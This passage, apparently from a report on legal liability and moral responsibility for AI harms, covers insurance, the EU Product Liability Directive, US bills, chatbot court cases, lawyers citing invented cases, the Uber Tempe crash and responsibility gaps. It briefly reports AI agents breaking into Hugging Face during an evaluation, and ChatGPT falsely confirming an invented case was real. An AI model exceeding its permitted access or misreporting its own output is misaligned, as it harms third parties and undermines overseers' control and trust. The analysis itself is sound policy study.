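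Developers also have to find an insurer willing to sell them cover, and in 2026 many general insurers have been moving away from offering it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market, issued optional clauses that took effect in January and let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were asking regulators for permission to offer their own exclusions. Specialist firms do sell policies for AI errors, typically with limits in the tens of millions of dollars. The Financial Times also reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower.

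Even $300 million of cover is only 3 per cent of the harm in the example. Added to the developer's own $1 billion, it raises the safeguard's value to $650,000, far below its $3 million cost. The developer would need $5 billion of cover on top of its own $1 billion for the safeguard to pay for itself.

The nuclear industry shows one way to fund large payments for harm. US law requires the operator of each reactor site to carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes to a shared pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that amount. A pool gives its members a reason to monitor one another, which could help where outsiders know little. But only a few frontier AI developers could share the cost, and they often use similar methods, so one flaw could affect several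 of them at once.

Courts could also award higher damages for near misses. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, wants laboratories to face consequences for smaller harms that suggest a catastrophe was reasonably likely. Suppose the flaw behind the $10 billion catastrophe also causes, on average, 90 minor incidents for every catastrophe. An extra $100 million in damages for each minor incident would make up the $9 billion that the developer could not pay after the catastrophe. This would restore the developer's full incentive to take care, and the developer would still be solvent when the first payments came due. However, a court would have to estimate the figure of 90 without ever having seen the catastrophe.

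### One injury under the EU Directive

The new Directive replaces rules from 1985, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*. A model already on sale by then stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it, which can happen through a software update.

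Under the 1985 rules, lawyers argued over whether software without a physical object was a product. The new Directive makes software a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and its preamble names AI systems. Developers count as manufacturers, and so does a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. Neither can use a contract term to escape a victim's claim, so the licence disclaimers that Nissenbaum counted among her four barriers no longer protect them from liability for the harms the Directive covers.

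The pharmacy could still argue that its assistant merely gave bad advice, because the Directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court ruled that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The pharmacy's customer probably has the stronger argument, since the software produced the answer by running, and the Directive's preamble recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". No court has yet applied the new text to a chatbot.

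Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the maker presented it, its foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning after sale and any cybersecurity requirements. If a product's purpose is to prevent harm, failing to do so counts against it. The assistant exists partly to stop dangerous combinations, and "my blood thinner" is a foreseeable way to describe warfarin, so the customer has a good argument. The pharmacy can't rebut it by showing that it took care. But it might persuade the court that people are entitled to expect only an error rate below 1 in 10,000. One wrong yes would then not prove a defect. If courts often accept that reasoning, disputes over defects will look much like disputes over negligence.

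Article 9 lets a claimant who has made a plausible case obtain relevant evidence from the defendant. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and can protect trade secrets. Here the customer could ask for the 30,000 test questions, the pharmacologist's comments and the records of earlier conversations.

The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Under Article 10, courts must presume a defect if the defendant withholds relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. They must presume causation once the claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it, as bleeding does from taking aspirin with warfarin. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, courts presume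 a defect or causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumption about safety rules will help fewer victims while the AI Act's high-risk duties are on hold, because developers cannot yet breach those duties.

The state-of-the-art defence in Article 11 could undo much of this. A manufacturer escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect at the time of release or while the product remained under its control. The test is what anyone could have known, so a developer's own ignorance does not excuse it. AI developers know that language models give false answers but often can't predict which question will produce one. A British court rejected the defence in a similar case in 2001, under a law based on the 1985 rules. Doctors could not yet test donated blood for hepatitis C, but the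 court ruled that the defence failed because the risk of infection was known. If courts treat AI errors in the same way, the defence will protect developers from liability only for kinds of failure that are new to science. EU countries may also restrict the defence.

The customer can claim for the bleed, since the Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the victim used it only for work, and loss of data, unless the victim used the data for work at all. It does not cover pure financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination, so the applicant whom the bank confused with a namesake would have to claim under some other law. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give their login details to an AI agent would bear any losses themselves. Excluding pure financial loss is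 a large omission, because financial mistakes may be among the most common harms from agents that shop, trade and pay bills.

### Harm in testing

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony by METR's president, Chris Painter, that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation and that some 700 took part in the break-in. No customer had bought anything, which raises the question of whether the Directive covers this kind of harm.

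A manufacturer is exempt if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. "Putting into service" means the first use of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, if nobody has already placed it on the market. The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that makes a product for its own use. If a developer's staff in Dublin rely on an unreleased model for their daily programming, the developer has probably put it into service.

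The definition is harder to apply to a test, which is meant to find out whether the product is fit to use. In 2001 the Court of Justice ruled that a Danish hospital authority had put a fluid into circulation by using it to prepare a donated kidney, although it had never sold it. But the court said that the rules did not cover uses contrary to the producer's intention, for example before manufacture was complete. An agent that escapes from a test seems closer to that exception than to the kidney fluid. Even if a court disagreed, Hugging Face could not claim under the Directive, which compensates only natural persons.

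A victim outside these limits has to rely on national law and will usually have to prove fault, which can include carelessness in running a test. The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. Claimants would still have had to show fault, so the directive would not have created strict liability. But because it built on national law, it could have helped people with financial losses in countries that compensate such losses. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

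The break-in revived the argument. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate on 22 October that split the parties that support the Commission's president. The socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a liability act that covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The AI Act deals with prevention and fines, but it gives an injured person no right to compensation. The split does not follow party lines exactly. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute lists the centre-right member Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law.

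Van Sparrentak is demanding more than a return to the old proposal. To make developers liable for harm during testing without proof of fault, lawmakers would have to base liability on the developer's activity, as the blasting rule does, instead of on the release of a product.

### American proposals

American courts could in theory impose strict liability on AI makers without a new statute, but Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that they were generally unlikely to do so under current law (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). Claimants are still seeking it. In St. Clair v. X.AI, a woman alleges that a chatbot, at users' request, altered photographs to show her in sexually explicit images. The National Law Review notes that she sued only the chatbot's maker, under three strict-liability theories: defective design, defective manufacture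 and failure to warn.

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley summed up the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, asked senators to consider strict liability for cases in which an AI agent injures or kills someone, or damages critical infrastructure. Liu reports that Ohm thought existing law might cover the Hugging Face incident, but expected years of confusing decisions without a statute. The break-in would probably fall outside Ohm's categories, since it injured nobody and Hugging Face is hard to describe as critical infrastructure.

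The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released as a discussion draft in early December, seems broader. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That description fits strict liability, but it could also fit a rule that requires some proof of fault. The sponsors' November press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), emphasised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Civil penalties may deter developers, but the money normally goes to the government rather than to victims.

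Other proposals differ mainly in what the victim would have to prove:

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | Apply product liability to AI systems, with strict liability for defective ones |
| CLAIM Act (draft by Representative Lori Trahan) | Make it easier for third parties to sue developers |
| Future of Life Institute's model state bill | Make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm without proof of negligence or defect |
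| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Shield developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they publish safety and transparency documents |

The AI LEAD Act would let both private claimants and attorneys general sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a law firm's note, adds that a deployer could be held liable in place of an insolvent developer. That would help victims of developers that can't pay and give deployers a reason to check their suppliers' finances. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reported on the CLAIM Act in October.

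Unlike the other three, the Illinois bill would limit developers' liability. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that it covers events such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. Strict liability has most to offer in such cases, because the harm is large and its cause is likely to lie inside a company that outsiders can't inspect. In return for limiting liability, the public would get documents, but METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much a developer's published report can leave out.

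### Innovation, small firms and misuse

Opponents say that strict liability would stop useful products from reaching the public. The Institute for Law & AI replies that developers would pay only for the harm they cause. That is a good answer if developers can also charge for most of the benefits they create, but often they can't. The model in the earlier example would earn its developer $4 million and cause $5 million of expected harm. If it also brought $20 million of benefits to people who never paid for it, releasing it would benefit society overall, but a strictly liable developer would hold it back. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, favours negligence for general-purpose AI models partly because negligence takes more account of such benefits to others.

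Liability can drive useful products off the market. Lawsuits drove out several American vaccine manufacturers in the 1980s, although vaccines did far more good than harm. In 1986 Congress set up a no-fault programme that pays injured people from a small tax on each dose. D'Souza's *New Report Explores Liability for Agentic AI* describes no-fault compensation as one of three options that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has examined for AI agents. It would pay victims quickly, but a flat tax charges careful and careless developers the same amount, so it loses the incentive to take care that strict liability was meant to create. Confining strict liability to catastrophic harm, as the Future of Life Institute's bill does, would reduce much of the risk to useful products while keeping that incentive for the worst harms. Developers of ordinary chatbots would then carry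 no new burden.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, pose a different difficulty because their developers may earn nothing from a copy and can't monitor, repair or recall it. The EU Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and makes a manufacturer that builds it into a commercial product liable for its defects. This rule suits a volunteer's code library better than a powerful model, because the business that integrates the model may be unable to find the flaw. It is also unclear whether a company can use the exemption if it gives a model away to attract paying customers. Legislators could keep the exemption for modest models and withdraw it for the most capable ones, whose developers knew when they published the weights that they were giving up control.

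Small firms fear that one judgment would ruin them and that they could not afford compulsory insurance. The law can give them some protection without harming victims. Under the EU Directive, a manufacturer that uses a small firm's software as a component can agree not to recover the compensation it pays from that firm, and the victim can still claim in full. Exempting small firms would be a mistake, because a firm with few assets already has the least reason to buy the $3 million safeguard. A small firm can also release a very capable model, and the danger depends on what the model can do.

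The fairness objection is strongest when someone else misuses the model. If a criminal uses an AI system to attack a hospital's network, it can seem wrong to make the developer pay. In a separate post, the Institute for Law & AI answers that small hostile actors have little money, so victims who can sue only them will go uncompensated. It recommends strict liability for developers and some deployers when AI contributes to attacks on critical infrastructure or to harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

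A developer's ability to prevent misuse is a better reason to make it compensate victims than their need for money, which is not enough by itself. Few people could build a biological weapon alone, so a model that refuses to help may stop the attack, and its developer can improve those refusals. A fraudster who wants a persuasive email has many other ways to get one, so making the developer pay would do little to reduce fraud. Most misuse falls between these cases, and often a business that deployed the model, or a person supervising it, could have stopped the harm more easily than the developer.

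## Responsibility of the people and businesses that use AI

A developer sells the same AI system for different jobs, and only the business using it knows which job it is doing and how much a mistake would cost. Suppose a chatbot answers one question in 100 wrong, and checking an answer takes $5 worth of someone's time. If a mistake would cost $50, the expected loss from an unchecked answer is 50 cents, so checking isn't worth it. If the answer is going into a court filing and a mistake would cost $20,000, the expected loss is $200, so checking is worth it.

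The best argument for holding deployers and users responsible is that they choose the task, gain from the work the system saves, and can often check the output before anyone relies on it. If the developer had to pay for every loss, deployers and users would have less reason to check, and careful customers would pay, through the product's price, for losses that careless ones cause.

The argument is much stronger for a business than for the individual who works with the system. The pharmacy chain can test its chat assistant, change supplier, have a pharmacist supervise it or take it off the website. It also keeps the money it saves on staff. An employee who reads the assistant's conversations earns a wage and works to a quota that somebody else set. The bank's loan officer could not see why the model had given the applicant a low score.

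### Two chatbots with the wrong answer

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot said that a traveller who had already flown could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but Air Canada did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights there and back and applied for the refund within a week. Months later, the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

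In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia, Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected all three of Air Canada's defences. The airline argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called that "a remarkable submission", and replied that the chatbot was just part of the website. The phrase about a separate entity is Rivers's summary of the airline's position, though writers often attribute it to the airline. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Finally, the airline relied on its contract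 terms but never produced them. It had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision binds no other court. Air Canada argued its case badly, and a company that files its contract terms as evidence might do better. Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness, but he had no evidence about how it had built or tested the chatbot. A deployer with a good safety case might persuade another tribunal that it had taken reasonable care.

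DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares Moffatt's case with a 2026 German case that involved fuller arguments, in which the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a cosmetic medicine practice. Its chatbot had falsely told a visitor that the practice's two directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The practice argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that nobody could tell why it had given this answer, and that an outside firm had built it from the practice's accurate web pages.

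The court treated the chatbot as a tool that the practice used to talk to patients. After the complaint, the practice fixed the problem with a new instruction and a filter on the German word for a medical specialist, which showed that it had enough control over the answers. The court also considered the error foreseeable, because people considering cosmetic treatment were likely to ask about the doctors' qualifications. The practice should therefore have made sure the chatbot answered that question correctly before launch. The judges left open whether a leading question from the user would change the result. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, notes that the practice may appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

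### Google's AI Overviews

Google both develops and deploys AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its search results, so the best-known ruling on them can't show how to divide responsibility between a developer and a separate deployer. But Google raised defences that any deployer might try.

Google's autocomplete suggested searching for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam". In January 2026 that search produced an AI overview that began "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. The system had confused it with other companies. The first source it cited, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publisher. The publisher and its subsidiary complained on 2 February by letter, by email and through Google's online form. A similar text still appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

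In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, the Munich Regional Court I granted most of the injunction the publishers wanted. Google had argued that it was only running a search engine. German law holds search engines liable for other people's content only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. The court found that the AI overview was Google's own content because it had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of the linked sources. Google could have compared the text with those sources without contacting anybody. The publishers could not have sued the cited websites over claims the websites had never made.

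Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, where a publisher is liable for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if readers could learn the truth from the article inside. The overview gave no hint that it might be unreliable, and the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link. Finally, Google argued that the text had disappeared after an update. This argument failed because nothing prevented the system from generating the same text again.

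Independent evidence suggests that users often cannot check AI answers. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Oumi that found AI Overviews were right 91 per cent of the time. For 56 per cent of the correct answers, the linked sources did not support what the overview said. A diligent user who followed the links would often have been unable to confirm a correct answer, let alone catch a false one.

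The ruling is narrower than some headlines about it. The court ordered Google to stop, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, but awarded no damages. Such an order doesn't require fault, which is close to some philosophers' view that a party can have to answer for harm without being to blame. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the publishers lost on two of the disputed statements. The court found one of them, that the publishers worked with a debt collection agency, not damaging enough to require Google to prove it true.

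The ruling is also preliminary, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal. Vetrugno sees the German courts converging on liability for whoever controls the system, but others are more cautious. The law firm SKW Schwarz finds that the Munich ruling and a second German decision take different approaches. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes an emerging debate, with a Berlin court ruling only days after the Munich court.

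### Whose agent is it?

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) argues from these cases, in *AI and Liability*, that AI agents are agents of the person or organisation that deploys them, and that the law should treat them that way. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their mistakes, and a company whose human agent signs a contract in its name must honour it. If a company could avoid these obligations by using AI, it would have a reason to replace its staff with AI even where the AI did the job worse.

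This argument about incentives does not depend on a theory of what an AI agent is. The rule leaves a company no worse off than if it had employed a person. In many legal systems, an employer is liable for an employee's careless work even if the employer was careful, so a deployer could not avoid liability by presenting its test results.

The analogy is less helpful when a consumer starts the agent. Visa and OpenAI are building agents that will buy things for people, and Schneier asks whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase that the customer doesn't want. Taken literally, the rule might make the customer bear that loss for telling the agent to shop. But the reasons behind the rule support holding the companies responsible, because they design the agent and can improve it.

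In the United States, JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details bear the resulting losses, ActuIA reported. *You don't want rogue agents* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the same day that it was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or carry out transactions either, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Bank of America is limiting their access while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. By late November, all three banks were warning customers that they could be liable for an agent's mistakes, according to *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

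The banks have a reasonable case, because they didn't choose the agent, and an agent that logs in with the customer's own password looks like the customer. They also have a commercial motive. Albu reports that American lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into accounts that pay more interest.

American law gives the banks some support. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer promptly reports a lost or stolen card or code. But if the customer gave someone the means of access, the limit does not cover that person's transfers until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. A bank can argue that this exception applies when a customer gives an AI agent a password, though the customer can reply that an AI agent is not a person and that no contract term can waive the Act's protection.

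Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay a $90 electricity bill and it pays $9,000. The customer chose to use the agent but had no way of finding the flaw, and the bank only followed an instruction that appeared valid. The company that runs the agent could have tested it on bills and built in a limit. Ordinary agency law suggests a fairer division than the banks' terms, because it generally binds people only to what they authorised or appeared to authorise. The customer would pay for a poor choice within the instructions, such as an expensive hotel, and the company would pay when the agent went outside them.

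Bank of America also wants a human to approve any money leaving an account. That would stop many errors, but it would also make the customer supervise the agent and share the blame for errors that get through.

### Lawyers who cited invented cases

Courts have punished many people for failing to check AI output, and most of the professionals among them are lawyers. In Mata v. Avianca, a New York injury claim, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research and got six court decisions that did not exist. When he asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT answered that it was. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading the cases. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names were on the invented opinions. He faulted them for filing the cases without checking them and for standing by them after the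 court questioned them, but he saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool for help.

Penalties have become heavier since then. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not deterring anyone and disqualified three lawyers from a case about the state's prisons. Only one of them had used ChatGPT, but the other two had let the motions be filed under their names. She did not punish their firm, which had warned its lawyers about the danger. Two months later a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were invented. It refused to award the other side its legal costs, partly because that side had not noticed the invented quotations.

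Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It held just over 500 decisions in early November 2025, and Charlotin was adding several a day. At three a day, the total would now be above 1,500. Many of the cases involve people without a lawyer. The database can include only the inventions that somebody caught.

It is fair to blame lawyers who cite cases that a chatbot invented. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes in a legal database that is independent of the chatbot, and vouches for a filing by signing it. Clients usually can't check the citations, and checking them shouldn't be the court's job. This doesn't excuse the developer of a chatbot that presents invented cases as real, but the developer isn't before the court and didn't sign the filing.

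### The moral crumple zone

Most work done with AI is harder to check than a list of citations. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a person nominally supervises a complex automated system but has little real control over it, that person may absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

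One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed, but the designers had built the light to show only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators then mistakenly cut the flow of emergency cooling water. Many early accounts treated the accident as human error, although the panel's design had contributed to the operators' mistake.

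Elish worked from a few case histories, so the concept describes a pattern but doesn't measure how common it is. It also doesn't show that operators are always innocent. Before accepting that the operator caused the harm, an investigator can use the concept as a reminder to ask what the operator could have seen and done. Jurors may need the same reminder, since they too can shift blame towards the user.

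In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, such as those that help decide on benefits or bail, and compared them with research on how people use such tools. Green found that people often could not provide the oversight that the policies required. They deferred to bad advice, overrode good advice, and had trouble telling the two apart. In earlier experiments by Green and Yiling Chen, participants who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted defendants' behaviour less accurately than the score alone did. The participants were online workers, not judges, but Green found similar problems in studies of professionals.

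Green worries most that a rule requiring human oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can buy an unreliable algorithm, put an official in front of it, and blame the official for its errors. Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using the algorithm, the agency would have to justify its use and show evidence that its staff can oversee it. This fits the assurance approach, because the claim that staff can oversee the system is tested like any other. The bank could slip 50 known errors into its loan officer's queue and count how many the officer catches. If the officer catches four, the bank shouldn't count the officer as a safeguard.

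### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked her bicycle across a road. Uber was testing the car with one operator, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, published its findings in November 2019. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and with each change it lost the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the system recognised an imminent collision. Uber had programmed it to wait one second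 before braking in such cases, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The company relied on the operator to step in, but the system did not warn her until 0.2 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The Board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television programme, and had her eyes off the road for about a third of the trip. Vasquez later said she had only been listening to the programme. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

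They also found that the company had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them. The Board found that Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs also contributed.

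Only Vasquez was prosecuted. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash for an undisclosed sum, and in March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Because she pleaded guilty, there was no trial at which her conduct could be weighed against the company's.

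The case only partly supports Elish's argument. Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake and a clear rule against using a phone, so she had far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island and deserved some of the blame. But Uber's managers had given one person a job that people are known to do badly. In experiments in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals begin to miss more of them within half an hour. A second operator, or a supervisor who watched the recordings, might have caught the phone use long before that night. The prosecutors may have had good legal reasons for their choice, since it is hard to prove a crime against a company whose fault is spread over many decisions. Still, the only person prosecuted was the one with the least power over the design of the test.

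### When it is fair to blame a supervisor

Blaming a supervisor is fair only if that person had a real chance to prevent the harm. This depends on time, information, authority and training.

Time is the easiest of these to measure. A loan officer who has to confirm 200 scores in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, the officer can do only 32 a day, so the manager who set the quota has decided that most scores won't be properly checked. In driving, the total time matters less than when the person becomes aware of the danger. Vasquez had several seconds to react if she was already watching, but 0.2 seconds if she depended on the alarm.

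The supervisor also needs information that doesn't come from the system under supervision. The lawyers could look up a case in a legal database, but Schwartz asked ChatGPT to confirm its own answer. The loan officer had only a number, and would have needed the applicant's date of birth and the record that the model had matched to the applicant. A confidence score would not have helped, because it could be just as high when the model had matched the wrong person.

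Supervisors have authority over an AI system if they can stop or overrule it without being punished. An officer whose bonus falls with every overruled score lacks that authority, even if the rules grant it. An investigator can check by asking how often supervisors overruled the system in the past year and what happened to those who did. If none did, either the system made almost no mistakes or supervisors did not feel free to object.

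Training has to cover how the system fails as well as how to operate it. Operators can't learn where to look for errors from a manual that only warns that AI makes mistakes. An operator who has seen a hundred correct results and no errors has learned to trust the system. Airlines deal with this by having pilots practise rare failures in simulators, and a bank could use its planted errors to train staff in the same way.

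If a supervisor lacked any of these through no fault of their own, most of the blame should pass to whoever designed the job, usually the deployer. The supervisor may still owe an honest account of what happened and be to blame for a separate wrong, such as watching television at the wheel. The EU's AI Act rightly makes deployers of high-risk systems responsible for equipping their overseers. Its requirements include "necessary support" but don't mention time, so a bank could appoint a well-trained officer with full power to overrule the model and still allow only 2.4 minutes for each decision.

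## Whether anyone is to blame: the responsibility gap

When a supervisor had no real chance to catch an error, most of the blame passes to whoever designed the job. But that person may have a good excuse too. Suppose the pharmacy chain tested its chat assistant well, the supplier built it carefully, and the staff had enough time to read its conversations. The assistant still tells one customer that a dangerous drug combination is safe. The customer is hurt, and it is hard to say who did wrong.

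Philosophers call such a case a responsibility gap, after an article by Andreas Matthias. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee its behaviour.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do, and so cannot control it.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
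4. So when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody who is responsible.

Matthias thought that society could not realistically give up such machines, and that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close the gap. Pessimists usually add a claim about the machine itself. According to *Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023), they hold that a machine lacks the capacities that would make it a proper subject of blame or punishment.

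Matthias extended the conclusion to legal liability, which goes too far, because under strict liability a developer can owe compensation for harm it took every care to avoid. It is harder to decide whether anyone deserves blame.

The claim that nobody can predict a learning machine fits some current systems better than others. Developers usually stop training a chat model before they release it, so they can test the version that customers will use, though not every question customers will ask. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an OpenClaw agent can edit the file that describes its own character while it is running. It may therefore behave quite differently a few days after someone tests it.

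Even for such an agent, the argument depends on what people must foresee to be responsible. The pharmacy chain's own safety case allowed for nearly 200 wrong answers a year, so the chain could predict that some customers would get one, though nobody could have predicted that its assistant would fail this customer on this day. A drunk driver can't predict which pedestrian the car will hit either, and nobody accepts that as an excuse. If responsibility requires foreseeing only the kind of harm, the makers of most AI systems meet that requirement. The argument then covers only kinds of failure that nobody had reason to expect, and each kind only the first time it happens, because after that the industry has reason to expect it.

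### Weapons and the wish to punish

Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in a 2007 article, *Killer Robots*. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have signalled their surrender. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. The programmers can say that they warned the military that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets. The commander who launched it did not choose the target and could not have predicted the choice. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a war is just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias, by contrast, expected society to accept the gap and keep using the machines that create it.

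John Danaher described a "retribution gap" in 2016. People who suffer a serious wrong generally want to see a wrongdoer punished. If a robot kills someone, the family may want this just as strongly, but the robot is not a fitting target for punishment and the people behind it may have done nothing to deserve it. Compensation from an insurer does not satisfy the family's wish because it punishes nobody. Danaher warned that the public might then look for a scapegoat, and the nearest candidate would often be the person in Elish's moral crumple zone.

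The wish to punish someone when an AI system fails is a good reason to worry about how courts and newspapers will behave. But it is weak evidence that somebody is guilty, because people also feel it after pure accidents. Danaher argued in 2022 that some responsibility gaps may be welcome, since handing a tragic choice to a machine can spare a person the burden of making it.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias described only one problem out of four.

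| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who can fairly be blamed | An avoidable crash involving an automated driving system that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their own decisions to one another | A doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis cannot give the patient the reasons for it |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their decisions to the public | Contractors who built benefits software for some US states could not or would not say why it had made mistakes |
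| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability or will to carry it out | A manager at a technology company sincerely believes that users' privacy is somebody else's concern |

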